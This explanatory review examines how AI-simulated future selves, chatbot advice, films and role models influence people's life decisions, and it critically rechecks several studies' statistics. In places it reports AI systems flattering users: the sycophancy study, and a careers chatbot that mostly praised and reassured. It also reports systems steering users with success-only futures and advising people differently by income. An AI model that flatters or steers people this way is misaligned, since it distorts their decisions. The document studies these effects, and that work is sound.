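A scenario invites focalism because someone has to choose its details. Also in 1998, Schkade and Kahneman found that students expected people in California to be more satisfied with life than people in the Midwest, although students in both places rated their own lives about equally. People who imagine moving to California think about the weather and forget that they would still have exams, bills and the same family. The scenario of the nurse's Tuesday includes a good lesson and a full night's sleep but leaves out parents' evening and a difficult class after lunch.

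The right kind of detail can help people predict how they will feel. In 2000, Wilson and colleagues asked students how happy or unhappy a college football result would make them. Students who had first written down what else they would be doing in the days afterwards made less extreme predictions. A scenario that covered an ordinary week, including the shopping and the marking, might therefore correct the nurse's idea of how much happier she would be. The added detail would still make that exact week less likely to happen, so a scenario can be a useful guide to how a life might feel even if it predicts events poorly.

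### Talking to oneself at 60

Researchers at MIT and the technology arm of a Thai bank built Future You, a website where young adults chat with a simulation of themselves at 60. According to the project's MIT Media Lab page, *Future You*, more than 60,000 people in 190 countries have used it. The page also tells users that the system can't predict specific details of their lives.

Users first answer questions about the people who matter to them, the high and low points of their lives, and what they hope for in work, money and family. They also upload a photograph, which software ages. GPT-3.5 then writes "future memories" for the character to draw on. The template for these memories describes the user as already "successful" in the career they named, so the success comes from the instructions rather than a prediction. In one example, a user who hopes to teach biology receives a memory of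 helping a struggling student pass the course, which could have come from Ruth's story.

The invented memories can also be sad. In Popular Science's *I spoke to a 60-year-old AI version of myself*, a reporter asks the simulation about its biggest regrets. It replies that it neglected the reporter's mother to finish a first book, and that she died unexpectedly before the book came out.

*Future You* (Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues, 2024) tested the chatbot on 344 people aged 18 to 30. One group talked to a future self. Of the three comparison groups, one chatted with a general assistant, one answered the life questions without any chat, and one only filled in the surveys before and after. The table shows how far each group's answers moved on 7-point scales.

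| Group | People | Change in anxiety | Change in future self-continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with a future self | 73 | −0.68 | +0.42 |
| Chat with a general assistant | 103 | −0.12 | +0.06 |
| Life questions only | 76 | −0.04 | +0.22 |
| Surveys only | 92 | +0.21 | 0.00 |

The future self had the largest effect on both measures, though its advantage over the general assistant in reducing anxiety narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059). Answering the life questions without any chatbot produced about half of the gain in continuity. The groups did not differ significantly in optimism, self-esteem or how much they considered the future consequences of their actions. Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that picturing the future may not be enough to make people pursue their goals. The unequal group sizes are also a concern. The researchers excluded 56 people who failed attention checks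 or had technical problems, and if more of them came from the group with the longest and most complicated task, those who remained in that group may have been unusually keen.

Later studies have varied how the future self appears. In a second paper titled *Future You*, Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 92 people talk with either a neutral voice chatbot or a future self, presented as text, a voice or a talking avatar with their own aged face. All three versions of the future self increased future self-continuity and motivation more than the neutral chatbot did. The three did not differ significantly, but with about 23 people per group, the study could reliably detect only large differences between them. People who found the conversation more persuasive also tended to gain more continuity (a correlation of 0.39). If text works nearly as well as a face, an ordinary chatbot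 can already produce most of this effect when someone asks it to play their future self.

In *Letters from Future Self* (Jeon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), young adults exploring careers wrote to their future selves, and a language model wrote the replies. Albrecht and colleagues report that the replies engaged people more than doing the exercise alone, and that letters and live chat had similar benefits.

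In *Conversations Across Time*, Liao, Kim and Yoon (2026) studied a smaller decision, cutting down on sugary drinks, in two experiments with 135 and 134 people. A chatbot that spoke as the person's future self seemed more personal, and people who found it more personal were more willing to cut down. In the second experiment, people felt more connected to a future self whose life had gone well than to one whose life had gone badly. Those who felt more connected also had a stronger sense of the danger and of being able to avoid it. These results are associations that extend only to people's intentions, so they don't show that anyone drank less.

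*Possible You*, by Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues, is the study closest to the nurse's question. The researchers assigned 209 people aged 18 to 24 to see one possible career or six, either as their own future in the first person or as an impersonal account in the third person. A control group explored a US government website of labour statistics. This comes close to testing a scenario against a description of the same job, but the published results cover the effect of the number of careers, not the difference between the first-person and third-person versions.

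People who saw several careers felt more connected to their future selves than the control group did (p = 0.025), while those who saw only one did not. Commitment to a career rose slightly among people who saw one and fell slightly among those who saw several, but both changes could be due to chance. People who found their futures more realistic also reported more commitment and hope. The researchers point out that this may be because people who already felt sure of their direction found the profiles more believable.

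A sample profile from the system shows that a "realistic" future self can leave out the odds of getting the job. An 18-year-old who names astronaut as a possible career meets a future self who recalls floating outside a spacecraft with the Earth below. The character mentions hard training and the strain of weightlessness, but not that NASA chose ten candidates from more than 12,000 applicants in 2021.

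### Deciding with two or three future selves

Poonsiriwong and colleagues, from the same research group, studied whether future selves change decisions. They recruited 192 people in the United States aged 18 to 28 and asked each to name an important decision for the coming year that they were still unsure about, in the form "Should I do A or B?" Of the decisions, 71 were about education, 50 about careers and 32 about moving. One person was deciding between law school and starting a family. Participants said which option they were leaning towards, then answered the same question again at the end.

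The researchers then randomly assigned people to five groups. One group of 37 had no avatar and thought about the decision as they normally would. In the second group, 38 people talked to a future self who had chosen A, and in the third, 39 talked to one who had chosen B. Another 38 talked to both. The last 40 talked to both and to a third future self, who had chosen an option C that the AI had come up with.

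Each avatar had the person's face, aged by 30 years, and a copy of their voice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the avatar's memories and replies. A future doctor wore a lab coat and appeared in a clinic. The conversations lasted at least seven minutes. To find option C, the model identified the kind of decision that A and B both belonged to, then looked for an alternative that suited the person's goals. Someone choosing between medicine and engineering who also liked teaching might meet a professor of bioengineering. The nurse might have met a 59-year-old woman who trains student nurses.

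The researchers told the model to show how each choice could lead to achievements, daily contentment and a sense of purpose. They avoided bad outcomes because imagining them can cause distress, according to the July 2026 Science News article *Struggling with a hard life choice?*

Among people who met two avatars, 34.2% switched to the option they had not been leaning towards, compared with 10.8% of the control group. Among those who met three, 20.0% chose option C, while 2.7% of the control group chose something other than A or B. Among those who met only the avatar for A, 18.4% moved to A, compared with 8.1% of the control group. Among those who met only the avatar for B, 15.4% moved to B.

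People who switched did so tentatively, and they reported weaker intentions to act on their decision than those who didn't switch. The researchers did not follow up with participants, so it isn't known whether any of them applied to a different school or turned down a job.

Changes in decisional conflict, which covers feeling uncertain and poorly informed about a decision, also did not differ significantly between the groups. Future self-continuity, the sense of connection to one's future self, rose in every group, including the one without an avatar (from 3.80 to 4.16). The groups again did not differ, so a stronger bond with the future self can't easily explain why people with avatars switched more often. People valued the avatars' reasoning about how life had turned out (5.85 out of 7) more than their realistic looks (5.33) or emotional warmth (5.01).

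### Checking the statistics

The researchers compared the groups with Fisher's exact test, which gives the chance of a split at least this uneven if the avatars made no difference. Anyone can repeat the test from the percentages and group sizes. The usual two-sided test counts equally unlikely splits in both directions, while a one-sided test counts only those in the expected direction.

| Comparison | With avatars | Control group | Published p | Recalculated p, one-sided | Recalculated p, two-sided |
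|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two avatars: switched between A and B | 13 of 38 | 4 of 37 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Three avatars: chose C | 8 of 40 | 1 of 37 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.030 |
| Avatar for A only: moved to A | 7 of 38 | 3 of 37 | 0.068 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Avatar for B only: moved to B | 6 of 39 | 1 of 37 | 0.054 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

The two main results are still statistically significant in two-sided tests, although the published p-values are one-sided. But the results are based on few people. If one of the eight who chose option C had chosen A or B instead, the two-sided p-value would have been 0.058, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers also made several such comparisons without correcting for how many they made. By a rough calculation, the true increase in switching with two avatars could be anywhere from 5 to 42 percentage points.

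The result for the avatar that had chosen A can't be reproduced. A difference of seven people against three could easily be due to chance. For B, the paper gives the control group's share as 5.3% in one place and 2.7% in another, and only 2.7% (one person) fits the overall figure of 10.8%. Even with that figure, the result is weak. Poonsiriwong and colleagues write that a single avatar roughly doubled the rate of switching towards its own path, and they base much of their ethical warning on this claim. The warning may be right, but these numbers don't establish it.

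In a regression, all four avatar groups changed their minds more often than the control group, most clearly with two avatars (p = 0.013). The regression counted changes in any direction, so it can't show that people moved towards the future they had seen. It also had 34 predictors, which is a lot for 192 people, and some of them measured how people felt after deciding.

Another difficulty is that some of the extra switching may come from spending more time on the question. People with avatars talked about their decision for at least seven minutes, whereas someone in the control group could press the button after a few seconds. Van Baal, a decision scientist quoted by Science News, would have preferred a control group that talked to another person, since that is what people usually do.

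### Widening the choice or steering it

The result for option C has had the most attention, and people read it in two ways. UCLA Anderson Review's *As AI Advances, Tools to Connect to Your Future Self*, which comes from one researcher's university, presents the conversations as widening people's choices by adding possibilities that they then took seriously. Pataranutaporn made the same case to Science News. People often treat a decision as a choice between two options when there are more, and someone who has spent months choosing between medicine and engineering may never have thought of combining them.

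Van Baal suggests that the new option could equally draw people onto a bad path. Marketing research has found that companies can attract customers to worse products because the products are new. Option C was new to everyone who saw it, and it was presented with a face, a voice and 30 years of success.

The experiment can't separate these interpretations, because no group was simply told about option C. People in the control group could pick something other than A or B, but nobody suggested what that might be. A question such as "have you thought about teaching bioengineering?" might have persuaded eight people in 40 as well, in which case the avatar itself could have added almost nothing. The chatbot's argument to the nurse included a similar suggestion, a job in a day clinic, without using an avatar.

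The experiment also offers no evidence on how people respond to unsuitable suggestions, because every option C was meant to suit the person. Such evidence would help show whether future selves widen people's choices or steer them. If they widen choices, people should accept suitable options and reject unsuitable ones. If they steer, people should accept unsuitable options almost as often as suitable ones when a friendly older self presents them.

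The result with two avatars seems more reassuring, because people moved in both directions, eight towards A and five towards B. UCLA Anderson Review takes this as a sign that seeing both futures helped people weigh them. That is possible, but the groups' similar scores on decisional conflict don't support it. People who hear two attractive accounts may also change their minds simply because the option they had neglected now sounds better. Showing both options also provides only limited balance when both stories end happily. The nurse would meet a contented teacher and a contented nurse, both aged 59, but wouldn't learn how many people regret either choice.

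Poonsiriwong and colleagues imagine a careers service that makes its partners' jobs look more vivid than others, but a model's tendencies could steer users in a similar way without anyone intending it. Camilleri, a behavioural scientist, described preliminary work to Science News in which a chatbot advised people with higher incomes to aim high and people with lower incomes to favour short-term stability. A system with that tendency could write an ambitious future for one user and a cautious one for another, and neither would see the other's scenario.

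Showing only success may also weaken people's judgement of their own chances. According to *fantasy realization* theory, tested in *Self-Regulation of Goal Setting* (Oettingen, Pak and Schnetter, 2001), people who compare a wished-for future with their present situation start to draw on their expectations of success. They commit strongly to the goal if their chances look good and weakly if they don't. An avatar that describes only the wished-for future leaves out this comparison. Wilson, a social psychologist who has studied letters to future selves, told Science News that chatbots could help people picture attainable goals but could do harm by encouraging unattainable ones.

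The philosopher Ruth Chang is developing a chatbot that takes hours to use and has users work through how each option might turn out well or badly. She thinks hard choices are often hard because neither option is better overall. On her view, more information can't settle such choices, and people have to decide which life to commit to. For the nurse, an exercise like this would include a second scenario set on a Tuesday in May, in which she is 39, has given up teaching and is back on the ward.

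## Effects of films, television and role models on life choices

The experiments on AI-written stories and simulated future selves measured only opinions, intentions or a choice made on a screen. Economists who study films, television and classroom visitors have followed people for months or years to see which exams they passed, what they studied and how many children they had. People created all of these stories, and most describe real lives. Several of the stories changed what people later did, but it is harder to tell which part of a story was responsible.

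### Information, example and emotional pull

A story about someone's career can give the reader information about a path, such as how long a teaching course takes. It can also provide an example, which is evidence that someone like the reader can take that path. It can have emotional pull, which makes the reader want the path whatever she believes about courses or her own chances. The nurse might respond to Ruth's story because she learns that people live on savings while they train, because a ward nurse managed the change, or because she is moved by the boy who asks how a heart knows when to beat.

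The difference matters when designing a chatbot that gives advice. If the information has most of the effect, the chatbot could leave Ruth out and list the facts. If the example has most of the effect, it matters whether Ruth is real, because an invented nurse is no evidence of what real nurses can do. Emotional pull requires neither accurate facts nor a real person, so it is probably the easiest of these for a language model to produce.

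Whether a study can tell them apart depends on what the researchers compare the story with:

| Comparison | What a difference between the groups would show |
|---|---|
| The story, or nothing | The effect of the story plus that of the outing, the visitor or the attention |
| The story, or an unrelated film (a placebo) | The effect of this story's content, with information, example and emotional pull combined |
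| The story, or the same facts without a character | The effect of example and emotional pull combined |
| The same story with a similar or a dissimilar main character | Mainly the effect of the example |
| The same events told in a more or a less moving way | Mainly the effect of emotional pull |

Most field researchers have used one of the first two comparisons.

### A chess film before an exam

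For *Role models in movies* (2021), Riley took 1,500 students from 13 secondary schools in Kampala, Uganda, to the cinema in October 2016, shortly before their national exams. A ticket drawn at random at the entrance determined which film each student saw. Some saw *Queen of Katwe*, the true story of Phiona Mutesi, a girl from the city's slums who discovers chess and learns to read so that she can get into a school with a chess programme. The others saw a placebo film, *Miss Peregrine's Home for Peculiar Children*, a fantasy about children with paranormal abilities. Few of the students had been to a cinema before, and the placebo gave both groups the same treat.

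The younger students, aged about 17, sat their exams a week later. The older ones, aged about 19, had a month to wait.

| Outcome | Share among students who saw the fantasy film | Effect of the chess film (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Younger class: failed maths | 27% | −11 |
| Girls only | 32% | −14 |
| Younger class: stayed to the end of upper secondary school, two years later | 27% | +6 |
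| Girls only | 21% | +11 |
| Older class: admitted to university | 30% | +6 |
| Girls only | 25% | +12 |

In the younger class, the film made no difference to English or to the total score, and the gain in maths came from students who had done badly in a mock exam. In the older class, overall scores rose by 0.13 standard deviations. The evidence that the film affected staying in school and entering university is statistically weak for all students together but stronger for girls. Girls seem to have gained more than boys, but the difference in the younger class's maths scores could be due to chance.

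Riley considered three explanations: that the film taught students what schooling is worth, that it raised their aspirations, or that it countered the stereotype that girls are bad at maths. The first is unlikely. In the film, Phiona goes to school to play chess, not to get a better job, and more girls went to university even though the film doesn't mention it. Riley had exam and admission records but no survey of what students believed, so she could not distinguish between the other two.

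The placebo, a fantasy film, also differed from *Queen of Katwe* in having no Ugandan characters, no characters based on real people and nothing about studying. The comparison therefore can't rule out that a film about a hard-working boy in another country would have worked as well. The study also had no group that stayed at school, so the placebo film could in principle have lowered scores, although Riley thinks this is unlikely.

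### Five years after an hour of video

The longest follow-up comes from an experiment in Doba, a remote and very poor district of Ethiopia. Bernard, Dercon and colleagues first described it in *The Future in Mind* (2014) and added results from five years later in a paper with the same main title (2026). The researchers randomly invited some of 1,152 households to watch four 15-minute documentaries about people from similar villages who had worked their way out of poverty. Others watched an Ethiopian comedy, and a control group only answered surveys.

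After six months, the savings of those invited to the documentaries had nearly doubled compared with the control group's, though from a very low level. After five years, husbands and wives in the invited households each worked almost half an hour more a day than the control group. Their households spent 36% more on schooling and owned household goods worth 29% more. Of the children aged 11 to 15 at the time of the screening, an average of 0.16 per household had finished primary school, compared with 0.07 in the control group. The sums were small (the extra spending on schooling came to about seven dollars), and families did not spend more on food. The comedy had almost none of these effects, so neither the outing nor the attention from outsiders explains them.

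New information doesn't explain these effects either. Bernard and colleagues asked about 15 activities shown in the films, such as buying a water pump, and invited households were no more likely than others to have taken up any of them. Their beliefs about the returns to fertiliser had not changed. Some of the clearest gains were in schooling, which the films hardly mentioned. People seem to have worked harder at their own goals rather than copied what they saw.

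Bernard and colleagues favour the explanation that the films raised aspirations. They measured these by asking people what income and wealth they would like to achieve and what education they wanted for their eldest child. After five years, viewers' aspirations were 0.12 standard deviations higher than the control group's. But the effect was smaller and less certain straight after the screening and at six months, when families were already saving more, so some of the later rise may have come from becoming better off. The researchers acknowledge this possibility and say they cannot prove that aspirations caused the change in behaviour.

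Households also reported most of the outcomes themselves. The interviewers did not know who had watched what, but the researchers found no usable official records to check the answers against, and insecurity has kept them out of the area since 2018. They doubt that the effects would be as large or lasting elsewhere. No household in the study owned a television, and most people watched one about once a year, if ever, so an hour of film about people like themselves was unusual. Most people who use a chatbot have more access to stories.

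### Women who visit a classroom

Researchers have also tested stories that people tell in person. In *Gender Differences in the Choice of Major*, Porter and Serra randomly chose four of the ten introductory economics classes at Southern Methodist University in Texas in spring 2016. They arranged for two women who had studied economics at the university to visit these classes, and each gave a 15-minute talk about her studies and career. One had worked for a charity in Nicaragua and then for a toy company, and the other had become a senior marketing director.

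About 9% of women in these classes normally went on to major in economics. The visits raised that share by 8 percentage points, measured up to about two years later, and had no effect on men. With so few classes, the visited ones could easily have differed from the rest by chance, and their students were in fact weaker on average. Porter and Serra therefore compared each group with the previous year's students, most of whom had taken the same classes with the same teachers. This comparison reduces the problem, but four classes is still a small sample.

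They also tried to find out whether the visits worked by informing women or by inspiring them. In the visited classes, 22% of women listed marketing or management as jobs for economists, against 6% in the other classes, so the talks had taught them something. But none of the women who listed those jobs went on to major in economics. Porter and Serra tentatively conclude that the visits worked by inspiring people. But their figures imply that only about 20 women in the visited classes gave those answers, and at the usual rate of 9%, only about two of them would have chosen economics anyway. The women may also have learned other things the survey did not cover, such as what studying economics is like.

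A much larger experiment in France supports the general finding but with smaller effects. Breda, Grenet and colleagues (2023), in *How Effective are Female Role Models in Steering Girls towards STEM?*, studied a programme run by the L'Oréal Foundation, which also helped to fund the research. The experiment covered 19,451 pupils in 98 high schools around Paris, and 56 women scientists made one-hour visits to a randomly chosen half of the classes. Among girls in their final year, the share who enrolled in selective science and technology courses rose by 3.1 percentage points from 11%, and the share in male-dominated ones rose by 3.4 points from 17%. Girls who were already good at maths accounted for most of the increase. Pupils also thought better of scientific jobs for at least six months, but they didn't like science subjects any more.

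The visits had no detectable effect on pupils two years earlier in their schooling, when they choose between science and other tracks. Girls already make up 47% of the science track, so a woman scientist may have seemed less surprising.

Visiting scientists employed by L'Oréal raised girls' enrolment in selective courses much more than visiting young academic researchers did, although both groups used a standard set of slides and met similar pupils. Breda and colleagues found that the most effective visitors made scientific careers attractive without dwelling on how few women have them. When pupils learned how scarce women were in science, they became more likely to agree that women dislike science and face discrimination in it. A story can therefore gain influence by leaving out an obstacle that the listener would need to know about. Leaving out Ruth's hard first winter would probably make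 her story more persuasive but less useful.

### Soap operas and family size

A film or a role model's visit lasts an hour or two, but a television serial can run for months. In Brazil, the Globo network made nearly all the popular soap operas, and the families in them were much smaller than real ones. Globo's signal reached different areas in different years, so La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, used census data for 1970 to 1991 to compare women in areas with and without it.

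La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) found that women who could receive Globo were roughly 5% less likely to give birth in a given year. The effect was strongest among poorer women and in the middle and later childbearing years, which suggests that women stopped having children sooner rather than started later. Access to the signal was not randomly assigned, but the researchers found no sign that Globo had expanded first into places where births were about to fall. The names parents gave their babies also suggest that the soap operas themselves had an influence, not just television. This shows that viewers took something from the characters' lives, though it doesn't prove that they copied the size of the characters' families.

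The evidence is weaker for *16 and Pregnant*, an American reality series that began in 2009 and followed teenagers through pregnancy and early motherhood. Kearney and Levine (2015) estimated that it reduced teenage births by 4.3%. MTV broadcast the series everywhere at once, so they had no area without it for comparison. Instead, they compared areas by how much MTV people had watched before the series began, and found that teenage births fell faster where people had watched more.

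This is convincing only if births in both kinds of place would otherwise have followed the same trend. Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner argued that they would not. The effect disappeared once they let trends vary with an area's ethnic make-up or unemployment rate. They also found an apparent effect years before the series was on television. Kearney and Levine replied that trends had been parallel in the years they studied, that a false result in one earlier period did not rule out a real break in 2009, and that their estimate held up in most other analyses. But the false result makes that estimate hard to trust, so the effect of *16 and Pregnant* remains unproven.

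### When facts work better than a role model

An older experiment compared the effects of stories and statistics on a real outcome, test scores. In Madagascar, Nguyen (2008) assigned schools to give nine- and ten-year-olds and their parents figures on how earnings vary with education, a talk by a role model, or both. According to Porter and Serra, local officials and community leaders chose the 72 role models. The figures alone raised test scores by about 0.2 standard deviations. Role models helped only if they came from a poor background like the pupils', according to Riley. The figures and a role model together helped less than the figures alone.

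Nguyen's result looks like the opposite of those from Ethiopia and Texas, where the researchers thought information mattered little. What people already knew may explain the difference. Many families in Madagascar had underestimated how much schooling pays, so giving them a figure corrected that mistake. The Ethiopian villagers already knew about pumps and shops. They also had better-off neighbours, but perhaps had never heard one explain, step by step, how someone as poor as they were had become better off.

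The speaker's background mattered in Madagascar, which is the best evidence in these studies that the example itself has an effect, since a rich visitor could deliver much the same facts. But the speaker's background may also make it easier to identify with them, so this doesn't rule out emotional pull. As evidence for emotional pull, Riley cites an experiment by Banerjee and colleagues in which *Shuga*, a television drama about HIV, changed sexual behaviour. Banerjee and colleagues present evidence that the drama's entertainment value was a main reason. None of these studies varied the facts, the example and the emotional pull separately.

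If stories and statistics each work by supplying what a person lacks, the nurse may need the statistics more. She has known teachers since she was five, so she doesn't need proof that ordinary people can do the job. She is less likely to know how many former nurses are still teaching after five years, and she can't learn this from Ruth. Someone who has never met anyone like themselves in the job they are considering might gain more from a true story.

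### From a shared story to a private one

Some of this evidence applies to chatbots. In several studies a single short exposure was enough, and nobody had to meet the person in the story. Breda and colleagues also cite an experiment by Del Carpio and Guadalupe in which a virtual role model encouraged women to apply for a coding course. Fiction can have an influence too, as the Brazilian soap operas did. A chatbot can easily provide the similarity that mattered in Madagascar by making Ruth a tired ward nurse of about the right age.

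But a character's similarity to the reader is no longer evidence of what someone like the reader can achieve when the character is invented. The students in Kampala could see that a real girl from their own city had succeeded, whereas Ruth resembles the nurse because the model wrote her that way. Porter and Serra considered a test in which male actors would repeat the two women's speeches, and noted that it would mean deceiving students about the speakers' careers. The real visitors could answer detailed questions about the job and hand out business cards. Actors could not have done either, and a chatbot could only make up Ruth's answers.

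Films and soap operas are also public. Brazilian women watched the same characters as their neighbours, and French pupils heard the visitor alongside their classmates. They could discuss the story, disagree with it and notice whether other people's views were changing, which may have strengthened or corrected its effect. The nurse reads a version of Ruth's story that nobody else has seen, so a friend who is a teacher can't point out what is wrong with it unless the nurse shows it to her. A chatbot also tells its story when the nurse is asking what to do, whereas the villagers in Doba had come for an evening's entertainment. No field study has measured how much either difference matters.

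The researchers also chose stories that encouraged things most people would approve of, such as passing maths or keeping children in school. In two of the studies, they still checked whether people had been drawn into something they were bad at. In Uganda, students who had stayed in school after the chess film did no worse in their final exams, though only 221 of the younger class sat them. In Texas, women from the visited classes did at least as well as others in the next economics course. Most of those drawn to economics would otherwise have studied humanities, and their grades can't show whether they were later glad they switched.

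## What people do after taking life advice from AI

Researchers followed the audiences of films and classroom visits for months or years, but most studies of AI advice lasted a few weeks at most, and some ended when the conversation did. None of these AI studies compared stories with arguments. They still matter for the nurse's question, because a story in a chatbot's advice can affect her life only if she acts on that advice.

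### Three in four people said they followed the advice

In July 2025, Luettgau and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, asked 2,302 British adults to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Each person chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered 16 questions that helped them settle on a problem. One of the career questions was whether they thought they had chosen the wrong career path.

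The researchers then randomly assigned people to one of eight versions of the chatbot or to a control group that talked about hobbies. The versions varied in whether the chatbot's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for concrete steps, and whether they included personal data such as demographic details and questionnaire answers. About 95% of people came back two to three weeks later and reported whether they had followed the advice.

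In the advice groups, 75.6% of people said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Personal data raised the share from 73.6% to 77.7%, while the other two features made no reliable difference. People followed 64.8% of the career advice, 70.5% of the relationship advice and 73.0% of the health advice. All three rates are below the overall 75.6%, so the researchers probably calculated them on a different base, which makes the differences between topics more informative than the exact rates.

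An AI model also rated how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming the main advice in each conversation was. People reported following high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time, and the stakes had no reliable effect on the rate. Luettgau and colleagues worry that users don't become more careful when more depends on the advice. But following advice about a serious problem isn't necessarily a mistake, since the advice may be good. A better test of people's judgement is how much more often they follow good advice than bad. The trial measured only how often they followed advice of any quality. It could hardly have compared good advice with bad, because a filter replaced messages it flagged as harmful before participants saw them.

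The advice brought no lasting gain in well-being. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby, but by the follow-up the two groups felt the same. People who said they had followed the advice felt better than those who had not, but this was just as true in the hobby group. Perhaps people who are ready to make a change are more likely to take suggestions and also more likely to feel better a few weeks later.

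### What the hobby group reveals about self-report

Six in ten people who talked with the chatbot about hobbies said they had followed its advice. The chatbot had no instructions to advise this group, but it still made about four suggestions in every ten exchanges. A suggestion to try a new board game is easy to follow, and a person can say they followed it without having done much. Nobody checked the answers, and the researchers acknowledge that some people may have misremembered or said what they thought was expected of them.

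If 59.5% say yes after a chat about hobbies, a yes is weak evidence that someone made an important change. The advice groups also received more suggestions, so they had more chances to follow at least one.

The gap of 16 percentage points doesn't measure how much the advice changed people's decisions either, because the two groups received advice about different things. Suppose a chatbot tells 100 tired nurses to look for jobs in day clinics, and 65 of them do. If 50 would have looked anyway, the advice led 15 more to look. If only 20 would have, it led 45 more. Finding out which is right would require a comparison with nurses who had the same problem but got no advice, rather than with people who talked about gardening.

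People who found the advice surprising were more likely to report following it. This is one sign that the advice did more than confirm existing plans, because people who were only reporting what they had already planned should have found it unsurprising. But the researchers didn't control how surprising the advice was, and people who enjoy new ideas may be more likely both to notice them and to act on them.

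### Career plans after a chatbot or a journal

A second trial dealt only with careers and compared a chatbot with a much simpler alternative. *Change in Adaptive Identity Processes and Well-Being* (Soh, Nepal, Vinoya and Harari, 2026, in press at *Technology, Mind, and Behavior*) reports the trial, and *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) summarises its results and analyses the conversations.

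The trial ran twice in the United States, first with 165 students and then with 277 young adults from across the country, of whom 224 finished. Each run lasted ten days. After four days of short surveys, participants spent four days on career exercises. They chose a goal, picked an obstacle and a strategy for dealing with it, planned three steps, and imagined their future self. Half did this in conversation with GPT-4o, and the others answered nearly the same questions in a written journal. Both groups filled in questionnaires at the end and again a month later.

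In the larger run, the chatbot group finished slightly less committed to their career plans than the journal group. The table gives standardised coefficients, where 0 means no difference between the groups.

| Outcome | Chatbot group compared with journal group |
|---|---|
| Exploring a chosen direction in depth | −0.08 |
| Identifying with one's commitments | −0.07 |
| Making a commitment (two questionnaires) | −0.07 and −0.05 |
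| Feeling that life has purpose and meaning | −0.08 |
| Career doubt | +0.04 |
| Career flexibility | +0.06 |
| Exploring a range of careers, one month later | +0.13 |

These differences are small, and those in the student run were not significant. They are also measured against the journal, not against doing nothing. Daily surveys suggested that both formats of the programme helped people, so the chatbot may have strengthened their plans, but less than the journal did.

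Both groups imagined their future selves, so both produced the kind of scenario the chatbot wrote for the nurse. The trial therefore can't show what such a scenario adds, but it suggests that talking to an AI about a career is not necessarily better than writing about it alone.

### Harm or useful doubt

Whether lower commitment is harmful depends on what people would otherwise have committed to. Soh and colleagues designed the programme to help people explore careers and then settle on one, and by that standard the chatbot did slightly worse. But participants in the larger run were 25 on average, and someone that age firmly committed to an unsuitable career would be better off with some doubt. The largest difference in the table also supports this view, as the chatbot group was considering a wider range of careers a month later.

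Other results make the doubt look less useful. The chatbot group scored lower on exploring their chosen direction in depth, so their doubt doesn't seem to have come from examining it more closely. The chatbot also gave them few reasons to reconsider. Nepal and colleagues found that only about 1% of its messages raised a difficulty the participant had not mentioned, while about half contained praise or reassurance.

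The chatbot asked people to choose a goal or a strategy about ten times per person over the four days, while the journal asked once and accepted whatever they wrote. When someone avoided choosing, the chatbot almost always asked again. Just over half of these repeated requests led to a commitment, but people worded these commitments less firmly than their other ones (3.8 against about 4.3 on a 5-point scale of certainty).

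People who received more requests to decide from the chatbot had more career doubt at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for their doubt at the start (standardised coefficient 0.25). The requests may have caused the doubt, but undecided people also avoid choosing, which makes the chatbot ask again. This was the only one of 32 such associations that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, and it came from 107 people. The requests can't explain the lower commitment, because people who received more of them were, if anything, slightly more committed.

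The nurse's doubt about teaching would be useful if it came from learning that 30 in 100 retrained nurses leave within five years, but not if it came from a chatbot pressing her four times to choose between two jobs, which would teach her nothing about either one. Both kinds of doubt get the same score on a questionnaire. Researchers could separate them better by finding out what people had learned and whether they later chose work that suited them, but that would take longer than a month.

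### A real donation that advice did not change

Researchers can rely less on self-report when they can observe the decision itself. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. One group discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, another discussed it with a fellow participant, and a third didn't discuss it. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers. The researchers told everyone that the money was real and what kind of adviser they would have, but only 64% of those advised by a person believed their adviser was human.

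People rated the AI more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by more than 0.9 standard deviations on each measure. Yet the average donation was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the experiment doesn't rule out an effect. By a rough calculation from the published figures, AI advice could plausibly have changed the average donation by anything from a £10 decrease to a £1 increase, compared with no advice.

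The advisers' recommendations help explain why people's preference for the AI did not affect their donations. When advisers named an amount, the AI suggested £37 on average and humans suggested £36. When the researchers asked the AI the donation question directly, with no participant involved, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations with participants, its suggestions were much closer to what people tend to give. The AI also affirmed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers.

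Participants in both advice groups had named an amount before the conversation, and this first amount accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the final one. Only five people changed their amount by more than £50, so the unchanged average does not seem to be the result of many large changes cancelling out.

### When the chatbot takes the user's side

An adviser that agrees with people could harm them by pushing them further in the direction they already favour. Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter users and support their views. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested its effects on 1,500 people across 30 tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger, investing, and forecasting the stock market. Each participant did ten tasks and was paid partly according to their choices.

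For each task, participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to no chat, a chat with an ordinary AI model, or a chat with a version instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary model was already sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it.

Even so, chatting with the AI made people's choices less extreme. People who leaned in opposite directions made choices that were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chat. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% had predicted that the AI would push people further apart. The more sycophantic version had a weaker moderating effect, and people who used it made choices that were not significantly closer together or further apart than without a chat.

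Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary model gave people enough useful information to outweigh its flattery. In tasks with a right answer, talking to it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. In the other tasks, nobody could check whether people had chosen well, but they became more confident that they had.

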